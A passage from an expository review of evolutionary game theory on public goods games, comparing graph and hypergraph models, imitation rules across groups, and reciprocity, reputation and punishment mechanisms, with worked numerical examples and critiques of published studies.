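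The estimate assumes that r for a given team size is proportional to the share of memberships in teams of that size, or r(g) = z p_g. It also assumes that cooperators and defectors earn the same on average, so that both can persist. Together, these conditions give the constant z = 1/Σ p_g².

Suppose 50% of memberships in a journal are in teams of two, 30% in teams of three and 20% in teams of four. The sum of squares is 0.38, so z is 2.63, and the estimated r is 1.32 for two authors, 0.79 for three and 0.53 for four. The calculation uses only the number of papers with each number of authors, and no data on citations, effort or quality.

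The estimated r was highest for teams of three in *Physical Review Letters*, teams of five in *Physical Review Applied*, and single authors in the society's oldest journal. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues interpret these as the optimal team sizes, where the benefits of more ideas and a wider audience most outweigh the effort of coordinating.

But the first condition guarantees that the most common team size, counted by memberships, has the highest return. Three authors may be common in a journal because three is the best number, or because a typical laboratory has a professor, a postdoctoral researcher and a student, and the estimate would be the same either way. It is equally plausible that physicists moved from less rewarding team sizes to more rewarding ones until moving gained them nothing. In that case r would have no peaks, because it would be the same for every size. The second condition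 would set it to 1, and the estimate from the same papers would be R = g for all teams.

The second condition also has a weakness because it uses the threshold for a well-mixed population. In the team's simulations, cooperators can survive below that threshold when individuals belong to few groups, and many authors have only one or two papers in a single journal.

The team then described each journal by a benefit parameter and a cost parameter, using a curve that rises and then falls with team size. For *Physical Review C*, a nuclear physics journal, the fitted curve peaks at 0.3 authors, while the estimated returns peak at three. The very low cost reported for that community therefore comes from a curve that misses that peak, the main feature of the data.

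Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the hypothesis that people have already optimised their groups, and that real authors do not divide neatly into cooperators and defectors. Testing the hypothesis would require a separate measure of how much teams of different sizes gain. Until then, the estimates describe how physicists publish but are weak evidence of how much they gain from cooperating.

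### When the game depends on the group

A modeller who lists groups can also record facts about each one, such as the condition of a shared pasture. Wei and colleagues used this in 2026 to build a model in which a group's behaviour changes the game it plays.

Every group is in one of two states. In the rich state its reduced factor is r₁, and in the poor state it is a lower value, r₂. Players earn and copy as in the 2021 model. After each update, all the groups of the player in question draw a new state, and the probability of the rich one is

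(share of cooperators in the group)^s.

The exponent s measures how sensitive the environment is to defection. At s = 0, every group that redraws becomes rich, whatever its members do. In a group of five with one defector, the probability of the rich state is 80% at s = 1 and 33% at s = 5. A group with only cooperators always becomes rich when it redraws.

The simulations again used 1,000 players, the minimum number of groups and 10,000 steps. The outcome of raising s depended on whether the poor game could sustain cooperation on its own, and on how much better the rich game was. For groups of three:

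- At r₂ = 0.775, the poor game could not sustain cooperation. If the rich game was only slightly better, a sensitive environment moved more and more groups into the poor state, and cooperation collapsed.
- At r₂ = 0.825 and 0.875, cooperation survived in the poor game anyway, and with a small advantage for the rich game it remained stable as s rose.
- If the rich game was much better, cooperation increased with s at all three values of r₂.

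In the last case, the share of rich groups fell and then recovered. Groups with defectors dropped out of the rich state under a stricter environment, so the remaining rich groups consisted mostly of cooperators. Those cooperators earned more, so others copied them, and the newly cooperative groups became rich.

Sensitivity can also depend on a group's current state. Wei and colleagues set r₂ to 0.8 and varied how readily rich groups lost their status. A stricter rule raised cooperation when r₁ was 0.89 but helped to destroy it when r₁ was 0.86. At the lower value, about 91% of the rich groups contained a defector, so a strict rule took rich status from nearly all of them and left too few to set an example. Both values of r₁ are below 1, so even the rich game is a social dilemma.

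Wei and colleagues conclude that larger groups support cooperation better than pairs, and explain that one defector does less damage in a group of five. That is true, but a group of five is also more likely to contain a defector. If half the population cooperates and groups form at random, the average probability of the rich state at s = 5 is 27% for pairs and 11% for groups of five. The comparison also holds r constant across group sizes, which gives the group of five a multiplication factor two and a half times as high as the pair's.

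## Who can copy whom inside a group

One objection to graphs that Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues raised in 2021 is that members of the same group cannot copy each other unless they are linked. A strategy can still spread from one to the other through a player linked to both, but that takes two steps because the player in between has to adopt it first.

### A second graph for copying

A reply to this objection existed well before 2021. *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco, 2007) gives a single population two graphs, one for who plays with whom and one for who can copy whom. A modeller who wants all members of a group to learn from one another can add the missing links to the copying graph and leave the games as they are. Modelling with graphs therefore does not require the block on imitation.

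Ohtsuki and colleagues worked out what happens in a two-person game when the two graphs differ. A cooperator pays a cost c for each partner, who receives a benefit b. Players follow a death-birth rule, and payoffs only slightly affect who gets copied. Cooperation then has the advantage if

b/c > (playing links × copying links) / (links in both graphs),

where each number is a count per player. Some examples:

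| Playing links | Copying links | Links in both | b/c has to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If the graphs have no links in common, cooperation never has the advantage, because players come to resemble each other only by copying. People who play together but never copy each other are no more alike than strangers, so a cooperator gains nothing from having them as partners.

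Under the formula of Ohtsuki and colleagues, a mismatch between the graphs makes cooperation harder when it comes from adding links to one graph, but not when it comes from removing copying links. Their conclusion that any mismatch makes cooperation harder is therefore too broad. As the last two rows show, a player with 12 partners faces the same threshold whether it can copy all 12 or only 4 of them. With fewer copying links, the players in each linked pair are more alike, which makes up for having fewer such pairs.

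Those two rows resemble the square lattice, where a player shares groups with 12 people and has links to 4. The missing links would make no difference there if the formula applied. But the formula assumes two-person games on a network with hardly any short loops, and overlapping groups create many, so the group game has to be tested separately.

### Letting everyone in the group copy everyone else

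Peña and Rochat tested letting everyone in a group copy everyone else. On scale-free networks, this cancelled most of the advantage of hubs. On rings, it helped cooperators slightly but consistently.

The benefit on a ring can be seen at the border between cooperators and defectors. Suppose that each player has links to the two nearest players on either side, so groups have five members and each player shares groups with four people on either side. Everyone to the left of the border cooperates and everyone to the right defects. With r = 0.6 and a fixed cost per game, the payoffs are:

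| Distance from the border | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Under proportional imitation, a player's chance of copying a better earner is proportional to the gap between their earnings. The cooperator at the border sees one defector who earns 2.0 more. If copying follows the links, the defector at the border sees only the two nearest cooperators, one of whom earns 0.4 more. The cooperator is then five times as likely to switch as the defector.

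If players can copy everyone they share a group with, the defector also sees the third and fourth cooperators, who earn 2.2 and 3.4 more. This makes the defector three times as likely to switch as the cooperator, and the break-even value of r for these two players falls from 0.71 to 0.5. Cooperators deep inside the block give defectors the strongest reason to switch, and the extra copying links let defectors across the border copy them.

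On a scale-free network, the extra links mostly join the leaves of the same hub, which dilutes the hub's influence. Peña and Rochat tried three ways of choosing among the people a player shares groups with: all equally, in proportion to the number of shared groups, and with small shared groups counting for more. Cooperation increased in that order, but it was highest with the original links. In the earlier example of a hub with 20 leaves, these rules change how often a leaf considers the hub:

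| Whom a leaf considers | Chance that it considers the hub |
|---|---|
| Linked players only | 100% |
| Everyone in its groups, small groups counting for more | 52% |
| Everyone in its groups, by number of shared groups | 10% |
| Everyone in its groups, equally | 5% |

(In the second row, each shared group counts for 1 divided by the number of other members.)

So the missing links affect the outcome, but not in a consistent direction. Adding them helps cooperators on a ring but hurts cooperators on a scale-free network. It also hurt cooperators in Szolnoki and Perc's simulations of very large groups on the square lattice.

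### The best earner or a random member

In a check reported in the appendix of their 2021 paper, Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues let players compare themselves with a random group member instead of the best earner. The critical r stayed the same for every group size they tried, but the population took longer to settle than under the best-earner rule, and longer than the replicator equation predicts.

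The earlier example with players A, B and C shows why the delay occurs. A switched with a probability of 11% after comparing itself with B, the best earner. If A instead chooses at random whom to compare itself with, it picks C half the time and doesn't switch, because C earned less. Its chance of switching falls to about 5.6%.

The check shows that the threshold does not depend on whether players can pick out the best earner. It is weaker evidence about missing links, because every member could still copy every other member in both versions. Players also looked at only one group at a time in both versions, and later work suggests this may be the more important restriction.

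### How many groups and how many peers

*A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of update rules with two numbers, s and q. Each player belongs to k groups of g members. A player chosen to update picks s of its groups at random and then q other members from each. It copies one of these s × q people and is somewhat more likely to copy those with higher average payoffs.

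The calculation assumes weak selection. Cooperation counts as favoured if a given share of cooperators is more likely to take over a population of defectors than the same share of defectors is to take over a population of cooperators. For the linear public goods game, this requires

R > g/(k h) + g(k − 1)/k.

The update rule enters only through h, which is

h = 1 + k(g − 1) / [(1/D − 1)(k − 1)(g − 1) + 1], with D = q(s − 1)/(sq − 1).

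D is the probability that two of the people consulted, picked at random, come from different groups. Lin and colleagues call it information diversity. It is 0 if the player looks at one group and 1 if it consults one person in each of several groups. When D is 0, h is 1. (The formula leaves out the case of one person in one group, because the player then copies that person whatever they earned.)

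Take groups of five and two memberships per player, so that (k − 1)(g − 1) is 4 and k(g − 1) is 8. If a player consults two people in each of its two groups, D is 2/3 and 1/D − 1 is 0.5. The bracket is then 3, which makes h = 1 + 8/3 = 3.67, and the critical R is 5/7.33 + 2.5 = 3.18. The other cases work the same way:

| Groups sampled | Peers in each | D | h | Critical R | Critical r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
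| 1 | 2, 3 or 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.57 | 3 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 3.18 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 2.78 | 0.56 |

If a player looks at only one group, the critical R is 5 however many members it consults. This is the same as in a well-mixed population, so the population's structure gives no benefit. If the player looks at two groups, the critical R falls to 3.33 even if it consults everybody in them, and to 2.78 if it consults just one person in each.

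If players consult every member of every group, h is k + 1 and the critical r in the second row is k/(k + 1). Sheng and colleagues had already derived this threshold for groups of two and three, and here it holds for any group size.

The gain from looking across groups shrinks as people join more groups, because no rule in this family can bring the critical r below (k − 1)/k. That limit rises from 0.5 with two memberships to 0.9 with ten. With six memberships and groups of four, as in Lin and colleagues' main simulations, the critical R falls only from 4 to 3.37.

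The advantage of consulting few people depends on players ignoring their own payoff. If a player includes itself among the candidates, the denominator of D becomes sq + 1. In the same example, consulting one peer in each of two groups then gives a critical R of 3.82, and consulting all four peers in each gives 3.57, so consulting more people now helps a little. Looking at a single group still gives a critical R of 5.

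The formula comes from an approximation that treats groups as barely overlapping. Simulation results matched the formula and showed the same pattern where it does not apply, including on networks built from Senate committee membership and from classes of drugs. In an artificial population with very uneven group sizes, consulting two people in each of two groups instead of two people in one group lowered the critical R by 11.6%.

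### Why it helps to look across groups

Everyone in a group receives the same share of its pot, so a cooperator earns one unit less from that group than a defector does, because it contributed that unit. If a player compares the two, the cooperator can come out ahead only because of what they earn in their other groups.

Copying makes the members of a group somewhat alike, so cooperators tend to have more cooperators among their co-players than defectors do. Under the assumptions of Lin and colleagues, where each individual belongs to k groups, the average difference is 1/(k − 1) cooperators per group. With two memberships, that is one extra cooperator in each group.

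Suppose r = 0.6 and the two people being compared share one group and each belong to one other. In the shared group, the cooperator is 1 behind. In its other group, the cooperator gains 0.6 from the extra cooperator there, and its own contribution costs 1 and returns 0.6, so it is 0.2 ahead of the defector. Overall, it is 0.8 behind. For k memberships each, the total difference is k(r − 1), which is positive only if r is above 1. The cooperator's gain from having more cooperators in its other groups exactly offsets what the defector collects from the cooperator's contribution to the shared group.

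When the player compares a cooperator from one of its groups with a defector from the other, the two draw on different pots, and the cooperator's tends to be fuller. The cooperator is ahead when r is above 0.56. The threshold would be 0.5 if the cooperator had a full extra co-player's contribution in both of its groups, but the player making the comparison shares one group with the cooperator and the other with the defector, and adds the same amount to each pot.

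A 2014 model shows what happens when players see even less. In most network models, players compare what others earned in all their games, including games with people they have never met. Gracia-Lázaro, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2014), in *Inter-groups information exchange drives Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, varied how much of this outside income counts. A player picks a group and a random member of it, and compares

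payoff in this group + α × payoff in all other groups

for the two of them, using the Fermi rule. At α = 1 everything counts, and at α = 0 only the shared group does.

The simulations had 1,000 players in 1,000 groups of ten, with between 2 and 32 memberships per player. At α = 1, cooperation appeared at an r of about 0.9 with a fixed cost per game and about 0.7 with a fixed cost per player. As α fell, this threshold rose slowly at first, then very steeply near zero. At α = 0 there was no cooperation at any r, because a defector always earns more than a cooperator in the same group.

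This result is less favorable to cooperation than the paper's concluding comparison with a well-mixed population suggests. In a well-mixed population, cooperation takes over once r exceeds 1. Here it fails even when contributors get back more than one unit for each unit they contribute, because a defector in the same group receives the same return without contributing.

The clustering figure used above gives a rough idea of the threshold's shape. If everybody has k memberships and payoffs only slightly affect copying, cooperators come out ahead when

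r > 1 + (1/α − 1)/k.

With ten memberships, the threshold is 1 at α = 1, 1.1 at α = 0.5, 1.9 at α = 0.1 and 10.9 at α = 0.01. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues conclude that a small amount of information from other groups is enough to start cooperation. This fits the curve, but the amount needed depends on how much the game returns on contributions. By this estimate, players who weight outside income at 0.1 cooperate only when contributing already pays for itself. Hubs and stronger responses to payoffs could lower the threshold, as they probably did in the simulations.

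The same study tested the opposite arrangement, with ten memberships for everyone and group sizes from 2 to 32. Cooperation then needed a higher r when α was high or intermediate. There were no hubs to copy, so cooperators relied on small groups that happened to contain no defectors. Members of such groups earned well and could spread cooperation to their larger groups, but only if people there took into account what those members earned in other groups.

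### Copying a successful group

Players might also judge whole groups before they judge individuals. In *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a player first chooses one of its groups, either at random or with a preference for groups whose members earn more on average. It then chooses a member of that group to imitate, either at random or with a preference for high earners.

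The two preferences favour opposite strategies. Suppose a player belongs to two groups of five, one with four cooperators and one with a single cooperator, and R is 3. The first group averages 1.6 per member and the second 0.4, so a preference for successful groups favours cooperators. Within the first group, however, the defector earns 2.4 and each cooperator 1.4, so a preference for successful individuals favours the defector.

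Half of the ten places in these groups belong to cooperators, so a player who chose at random both times would copy a cooperator half the time. If the weight of each option is e raised to its payoff in the group, the other chances are:

- successful group, then a random member: 66%
- successful group, then a successful member: 48%
- random group, then a successful member: 34%

A later paper, *When groups attract* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), gives simple thresholds for these three rules in large populations where everybody belongs to k groups of g members and no two people share more than one group. Players count themselves among the members they may choose. Selection is weak, as in the framework of Lin and colleagues.

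| Choice of group | Choice of member | Critical r | Critical R for g = 5, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | By payoff | 1 | 5 |
| By average payoff | By payoff | k(g + 1) / [k(g + 1) + g − 1] | 3.75 |
| By average payoff | Random | k / (k + g − 1) | 1.67 |

The first row matches the result of Lin and colleagues: the structure doesn't help a player who learns from one group chosen at random. The value in the last row is far below any in their family of rules. Comparing group averages separates the benefit of having cooperators in a group from the cost of cooperating. Choosing a random member to copy then avoids favouring defectors, who don't bear that cost.

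In their 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues say that rules with a random choice of group hinder cooperation, since the critical r is always above 1. The excess is small, though. For 100 players in groups of five, the formula in the 2026 paper gives 99/95, or about 1.04. Random mixing in a finite population gives the same value, because a cooperator cannot be its own co-player and so meets slightly fewer cooperators than a defector does. These rules therefore remove the benefit of the network but hinder cooperation no more than random mixing does.

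People might not use the most helpful rule, so the 2026 model lets the rules themselves spread. Each player has both a strategy and a way of choosing whom to imitate, and copies both from the player it imitates. Occasionally, a player adopts a random combination of the two. Cooperation counts as favoured here if cooperators make up more than half of the population in the long run.

With all three rules in the population, the critical R in the example is 3.75, the same as when everyone prefers both successful groups and successful individuals. Competition between the rules therefore removes much of the benefit that copying successful groups could bring by itself.

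Wang and colleagues report that cooperation and the preference for successful groups reinforce each other. They studied 24 real networks of 31 to 510 people, including networks of co-authors, email contacts and political collaborators. In every network, the threshold for cooperation was lowest when players chose a successful group and then copied a random member. In the five political networks, the critical R divided by average group size was about 0.10 under this rule, 0.85 when players also preferred successful members, and 1.21 when they chose the group at random.

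The effect on which rule spreads looks more modest. In a network of historians who wrote together, cooperators with the group-based rule made up 15.1% of the population, compared with 12.8% and 12.7% for cooperators with the other two rules. If payoffs had no influence, each share would be 16.7%. Cooperators were in the minority overall, and the share with the group-based rule fell the least below 16.7%.

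### Missing links or missing groups?

The results above depend more on whether players copy people from several groups than on the links between members of the same group, which are the focus of the criticism of graphs. When groups have five members and each player belongs to two groups, the critical R is 3.33 if players consult all four other members of each group and 2.78 if they consult only one in each. It rises to 5 if they consult people in only one group.

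Under the neighbourhood-group rule, many members of a group are not linked to each other, but every player is linked to at least one other member of each of its groups, because each group is centred on the player or on one of its neighbours. On the square lattice, a player can therefore copy at least one person in each of its five groups.

Wang and Szolnoki's weak-selection results for that lattice also suggest that missing links are not the main obstacle. The same links are missing under both update rules they compare, but the critical R is 5 under the Fermi rule, where a player compares itself with a single neighbour, and 3.57 under the death-birth rule, where it chooses among all four. The measure of information diversity does not carry over directly because the four neighbours share a group with one another, although each also plays in groups that the others do not belong to.

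The criticism does not apply if the graph is a projection of known groups and the game uses those groups, because any two people who share a group are linked.

Missing links between group members matter most on scale-free networks. A modeller who reports that hubs promote cooperation on these networks should test whether the result holds when group members can copy each other, which requires only a second graph to define who can copy whom.

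Copying successful groups is harder to represent in a graph whose only nodes are players. The player has to know which people form a group and what they earned on average. No set of copying links contains that information, but adding a list of groups makes this kind of learning possible.

The models of Lin and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues also let players draw new people to copy each time they update, so they can eventually copy anyone in a group. A graph permanently fixes whom each player can copy. A simulation could separate the two effects by giving every player two fixed people to copy, who would be in the same group in half of the runs and in different groups in the other half.

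## Reciprocity, reputation and punishment among group members

The cooperators and defectors in the previous sections behave the same way in every round, whatever the others do. Reciprocity, reputation and punishment require players who react to one another. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that a modeller cannot implement these mechanisms without knowing who is connected to whom in a group. But reciprocity is harder in groups than in pairs even without a network, and this difficulty must be distinguished from any that a graph adds.

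### Withholding hurts everyone

In a repeated two-person game, a player can answer a partner's defection by defecting in the next round, and only that partner loses. In a public goods game, withholding a contribution reduces every other member's payoff by the same amount, including the payoffs of those who contributed. If the contributors respond by withholding theirs too, one defection can end all cooperation in the group. Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues note in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* (2014) that it is hard to tell towards whom a group member should reciprocate.

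Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published the classic model of this problem in 1988. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015) describes the model as matching defectors against reciprocators who cooperate only if enough of the other players cooperated in the previous round.

A simple version shows why group size matters. Suppose that groups form at random and play 25 rounds on average, and that nobody makes mistakes. Reciprocators contribute in the first round and continue only if all the others contributed too. In the first round, a reciprocator earns 1 − r less than a defector would in its place. It makes up for this only if the whole group consists of reciprocators, who then earn R − 1 each in the remaining 24 rounds. If x is the share of reciprocators in the population, they do better than defectors when

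24(R − 1)x^(g − 1) > 1 − r.

The share they need rises steeply with group size, whether r or R stays constant:

| Group size g | Share needed at r = 0.6 | Share needed at R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 2% |
| 5 | 30% | 49% |
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 20 | 71% | 87% |

Less demanding reciprocators can spread from a smaller initial share of the population. In groups of five at r = 0.6, those who require only two other contributors need a share of about 6%. But three of them will keep contributing alongside a defector, who benefits in every round, so their share stops rising at about 65% and defectors never disappear. A stricter rule keeps defectors out once it is common, but it rarely becomes common.

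Part of the difficulty may come from treating contributions as all or nothing. *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"* (2010) let players vary how much they gave, and reciprocity then succeeded from a much wider range of starting points. But reciprocators had a realistic chance of invading a population of defectors only when r was close to its maximum.

### Strategies based on a count

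Later theory replaced the threshold with finer-grained responses. In *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) recommend *proportional tit-for-tat*, under which a player cooperates with a probability equal to the share of co-players who cooperated in the previous round. In the long run, this player contributes as often as its co-players do on average. Everyone receives the same share of the pot, so the player's payoff also equals the average payoff of the others, in groups of any size.

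Such a player cannot be exploited for long, but it has little influence in a large group. One member's defection lowers its probability of cooperating by 100 percentage points in a pair, 25 in a group of five and about 5 in a group of 20. According to the same 2014 paper, some strategies fix the average payoff of the co-players, whatever they do, but a lone player can use them only if the group size g is at most 2R/(R − 1). At R = 3, that means groups of up to three. Players who agree on a joint strategy can fix the others' average payoff in larger groups, and at R = 3 ten allies are enough in a group of 20.

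Pinheiro and colleagues searched a wider set of strategies, covering every one that bases its next move on the number of contributors in the previous round. There are 128 such strategies for groups of five and 4,096 for groups of ten. The most successful was *All-or-None*, which cooperates only after a round in which all members cooperated or all defected. If one member defects by mistake, everyone defects in the next round, which leads everyone to cooperate again in the round after that.

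All-or-None also discourages deliberate defection. A player who defects once gains 1 − r in that round but loses R − 1 in the next, when nobody contributes. Defecting therefore brings no net gain if R is at least 2g/(g + 1), which is 1.67 in groups of five and 1.90 in groups of 20. Because the required R never exceeds 2, this strategy can sustain cooperation in large groups at a very low r, at least while mistakes are rare.

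A round is more likely to include a mistake when the group is large. If each player fails to contribute by mistake 5% of the time, a round in which everyone means to contribute has at least one such mistake 23% of the time with five members and 64% with 20. All-or-None also does better than unconditional defection only when a minimum share of the population uses it.

Pinheiro and colleagues found that All-or-None succeeded in groups of 2 to 10, but they kept r at 0.85, so R rose from 1.7 to 8.5 as groups grew. Hilbe and colleagues (2015) kept R at 2.4 and allowed any strategy based on the player's own last move and the number of co-players who cooperated. The population spent more than 20% of the time near All-or-None in groups smaller than five, but only 12% in groups of seven. Larger groups increasingly favoured defectors and players who cooperate just enough to earn more than the rest.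 Hilbe and colleagues conclude that repetition alone cannot sustain cooperation in large groups unless the public good becomes more productive as the group grows.

Strategies with longer memory offer another way to sustain cooperation. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (Murase and Baek, 2021) presents a strategy that is designed for full cooperation and never lets co-players end up better off than the player using it. But in a group of g players, that player has to remember the last 2g − 1 rounds, which is nine rounds in a group of five.

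Group size also affects how people play repeated games. In the experiment reported in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) varied the number of players but held constant the payoffs when everyone cooperates, when everyone defects, and when a single player deviates from either. Cooperation still fell as groups grew, and they attribute this to greater uncertainty about what the others would do. Neither their explanation nor the theory above involves a network.

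### Counts, records and access

The strategies above need very little information. Anyone who knows r can work out from their share of the pot how many people contributed, without knowing who they were or having a link to any of them. The only condition is that players see each pot separately, since a total from five pots would not show which group had the defector.

Other mechanisms need more. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, sort reciprocity by the experience behind a decision. Direct reciprocity depends on how the other person treated me, indirect reciprocity on how that person treated others, and generalised reciprocity on how people in general treated me. Direct and indirect reciprocity require players to recognise individuals, while generalised reciprocity does not. In a group game, what a player can do with the information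 also matters:

| Mechanism | What a player must know | What a player must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, proportional tit-for-tat, All-or-None | How many contributed | Withhold a contribution |
| Image scoring | The record of each co-player, or their average | Withhold a contribution |
| Choice of members | The record of each candidate | Refuse entry to the group |
| Punishment or reward | Who contributed | Fine or reward one member |
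| Private favours between members | How one member behaved | Help or refuse that member |

Only punishment, reward and private favours need a connection from one particular member to another. Reputation can spread through a public record or gossip from outside the group.

*Image scoring* gives every player a public score that rises after a contribution and falls after a defection. *Partner selection supports reputation-based cooperation in a Public Goods Game* (Vilone, Giardini and Paolucci, 2014) builds on an earlier group model by Suzuki and Akiyama. Scores run from −5 to 5, and each player contributes if the average score of its co-players meets its personal standard. Successful standards spread from one generation to the next.

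Suzuki and Akiyama found that cooperation evolved in groups of four but declined in larger ones, and attributed the decline to the difficulty of observing many reputations. But every player in their model sees its co-players' average score without effort. The decline more likely occurs because the average obscures individual scores. One defector with a score of −5 among perfect co-players lowers the average to 1.7 in a group of four, but only to 4.5 in a group of 20. A player who reacts withholds its contribution from everyone and loses a point of its own reputation. Knowing each member's record therefore helps little if players can respond only by withholding from the whole group.

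### Punishment and reputation on graphs

Punishment avoids this problem because a fine affects only the person fined. But it creates a second dilemma, since punishing is costly and a cooperator can leave it to others.

Researchers studied both punishment and reputation in structured populations long before 2021. In *Punishment and reputation in spatial public goods games*, Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund (2003) considered groups of three, in which territoriality alone promoted cooperation. Hauert (2007) reports in *Reward & Punishment* that the opportunity to punish made players much more willing to cooperate and largely suppressed antisocial strategies. When players also had a reputation for being willing or unwilling to punish, the outcomes were highly cooperative and fair. Oddly, reputation had this effect by making players more likely to exploit those who would not punish them.

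An example suggests how opportunists who exploit non-punishers can make punishment worthwhile. In a group of three with R = 2, a player saves 0.33 by withholding a contribution. An opportunist therefore does better to contribute if a co-player is known to impose a fine of 0.5, and to defect if nobody punishes. Two opportunists who contribute because of a punisher's reputation add 1.33 to that punisher's income. Cooperators who never punish miss out on this income, so a reputation for punishing can repay its cost.

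Later lattice models specify who may punish whom. In *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions* (2010), both contributors and defectors on a square lattice can be punishers. Each punisher fines every defector among its interaction partners and pays a cost for each fine. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues also added punishers to the spatial game in *Punish, but not too hard* (2010) to study how costly punishment spreads.

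Choosing groups differently removes the problem of unlinked members. *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (2013) gives each player eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones, and defines groups as two-by-two blocks. Each player belongs to four blocks and can punish the other members of each. Any two members of a block are neighbours, so the graph links every pair of players within a group.

Some reputation models also place players on a graph. In *Reputation-Based Investment Helps to Optimize Group Behaviors in Spatial Lattice Networks*, Ding, Cao and colleagues (2016) put players on a lattice and made investment depend on reputation. Vilone and colleagues tried image scoring on a *small-world network*, a ring of players linked to their nearest neighbours, with a few links rewired at random. Each round, they formed a group from one player and g − 1 of its neighbours. These neighbours need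 not be linked to one another, but everyone can see everyone's score. In groups of four, the population always moved towards full cooperation, although large populations could take thousands of generations.

These models show that "impossible" is too strong. Each needed a rule for who belongs to a group and a rule for what its members know or can do, and the modellers supplied both while still using a graph.

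### Choosing members by reputation

Vilone and colleagues got much faster results when groups could choose some of their members. They used a bipartite graph of about 200 players and rebuilt it in every round. Each player first joined exactly one group, which filled three-quarters of the places. The groups then filled the remaining places with outsiders, in one of two ways:

- *At random.* Any outsider could join.
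- *By reputation.* The group drew an outsider at random and accepted it only if its image score was positive. It took someone with a bad score only if nobody in the population had a good one.

After ten rounds of forming groups and playing, the players reproduced according to their payoffs. When groups chose outsiders by reputation, the population reached full cooperation within about ten generations, in groups of both 4 and 20. When groups took in outsiders at random, cooperation ended lower than in the original model without a network.

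The improvement therefore came from the groups' ability to turn defectors away, not from the bipartite structure, which both versions had. Refusing entry, like a fine, affects one person and does not harm the contributors in the group.

The result for groups of 20 also depends on a very productive public good. Vilone and colleagues kept r at 0.85, so R was 17. If ten others in a group of 20 contribute, a contributor admitted to that group earns 8.35, only 0.15 less than by defecting. Players therefore have far more to gain from being admitted than from withholding a contribution. At R = 3, r in a group of 20 would be 0.15, and the same contributor would earn only 0.65, which is 0.85 less than by defecting. Vilone and colleagues ran the original model without a network at R = 3, where cooperation fell sharply with group size, but they obtained the fast results with partner choice at r = 0.85.

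Partner choice in this model requires a public score for everyone in the population, but no links between members. Vilone and colleagues themselves call such a score unrealistic and suggest gossip as a substitute. With gossip, it would matter who talks to whom.

### What the links leave open

If two people share a group but have no link, the graph doesn't specify whether they can observe and remember each other's contributions, or whether they can fine or reward each other. The modeller has to decide, and these decisions can change the outcome even if the groups stay the same.

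On the square lattice with groups of five, for example, an ordinary cooperator at a straight border earns more than the defector beside it if r is above 0.45, as noted earlier. The threshold is lower for *conditional cooperators*, who contribute to a group only if all its other members are conditional cooperators too. Four of the border player's five groups contain a defector, so it contributes only in the group centred on the player behind it, where it earns R − 1. The defector beside it earns nothing, because no conditional cooperator contributes to a group that includes it. The conditional cooperator therefore earns more whenever R is above 1, or r above 0.2.

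This assumes that players know every group member's type. If they know only the types of members they are linked to, some unknowingly contribute to pots shared with a defector, and the value rises to 0.27.

The same comparison can be made for punishers. Suppose a punisher pays 0.1 to fine a defector 0.3 for each pot they share. Counting each shared pot separately, a punisher at the border meets a defector seven times, but only two of these meetings are with a defector it is linked to.

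| Player at the border | r needed if all group members count | r needed if only linked members count |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cooperator | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Punisher | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Conditional cooperator | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Punishment loses most of its benefit if punishers can reach only the members they are linked to, while conditional cooperation keeps most of its advantage. Even without links, conditional cooperators could infer from the size of the pot that somebody had defected, although they would find out one round late.

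A hypergraph does not settle these questions, because a hyperedge shows that five people share a pot but not which of them are connected to one another. It solves the problem of not "knowing who is connected to whom in a group" only if the modeller assumes that everyone is connected to everyone, and a modeller who uses the neighbourhood-group rule can make the same assumption. That assumption may be reasonable for a small fishing crew and wrong for donors to an anonymous fund, though both would appear as the same hyperedge. The 2021 hypergraph model does not test this, because its players simply cooperate or defect and keep no record of one another.

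A hypergraph can apply these mechanisms within the groups that actually share a pot. In the earlier four-person example, A never shares a pot with D, but the neighbourhood-group rule puts them in the same group of four. If A were a punisher, it would then pay to fine D, and if A were a conditional cooperator, it would stop contributing because of D, even though D takes nothing from A's real group.

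When members can observe, reward or punish only some of the others in their group, a modeller can keep the list of groups and add two directed graphs, one showing who observes whose contributions and one showing who can reward or punish whom. Direction matters because a manager may see what an employee does when the employee does not see what the manager does. A group of five has 20 directed pairs, and a single hyperedge does not distinguish among them.

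## Linear and nonlinear payoffs: when pairwise models are enough

How a pot pays its members is separate from whether they can see, copy or punish one another. In the linear game, where each extra contribution adds the same benefit, the pot pays exactly what a set of two-person games would pay. Most of the models so far use the linear game, so this equivalence limits what we can learn about groups from their results.

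### Splitting the pot

In a group of g, a cooperator gives each of the other g − 1 members r = R/g and is 1 − r worse off. If we spread that loss evenly over the g − 1 partners, the group game becomes a set of two-person games, one for each pair of members. In each of them, a cooperator

- gives the partner r, and
- pays (1 − r)/(g − 1).

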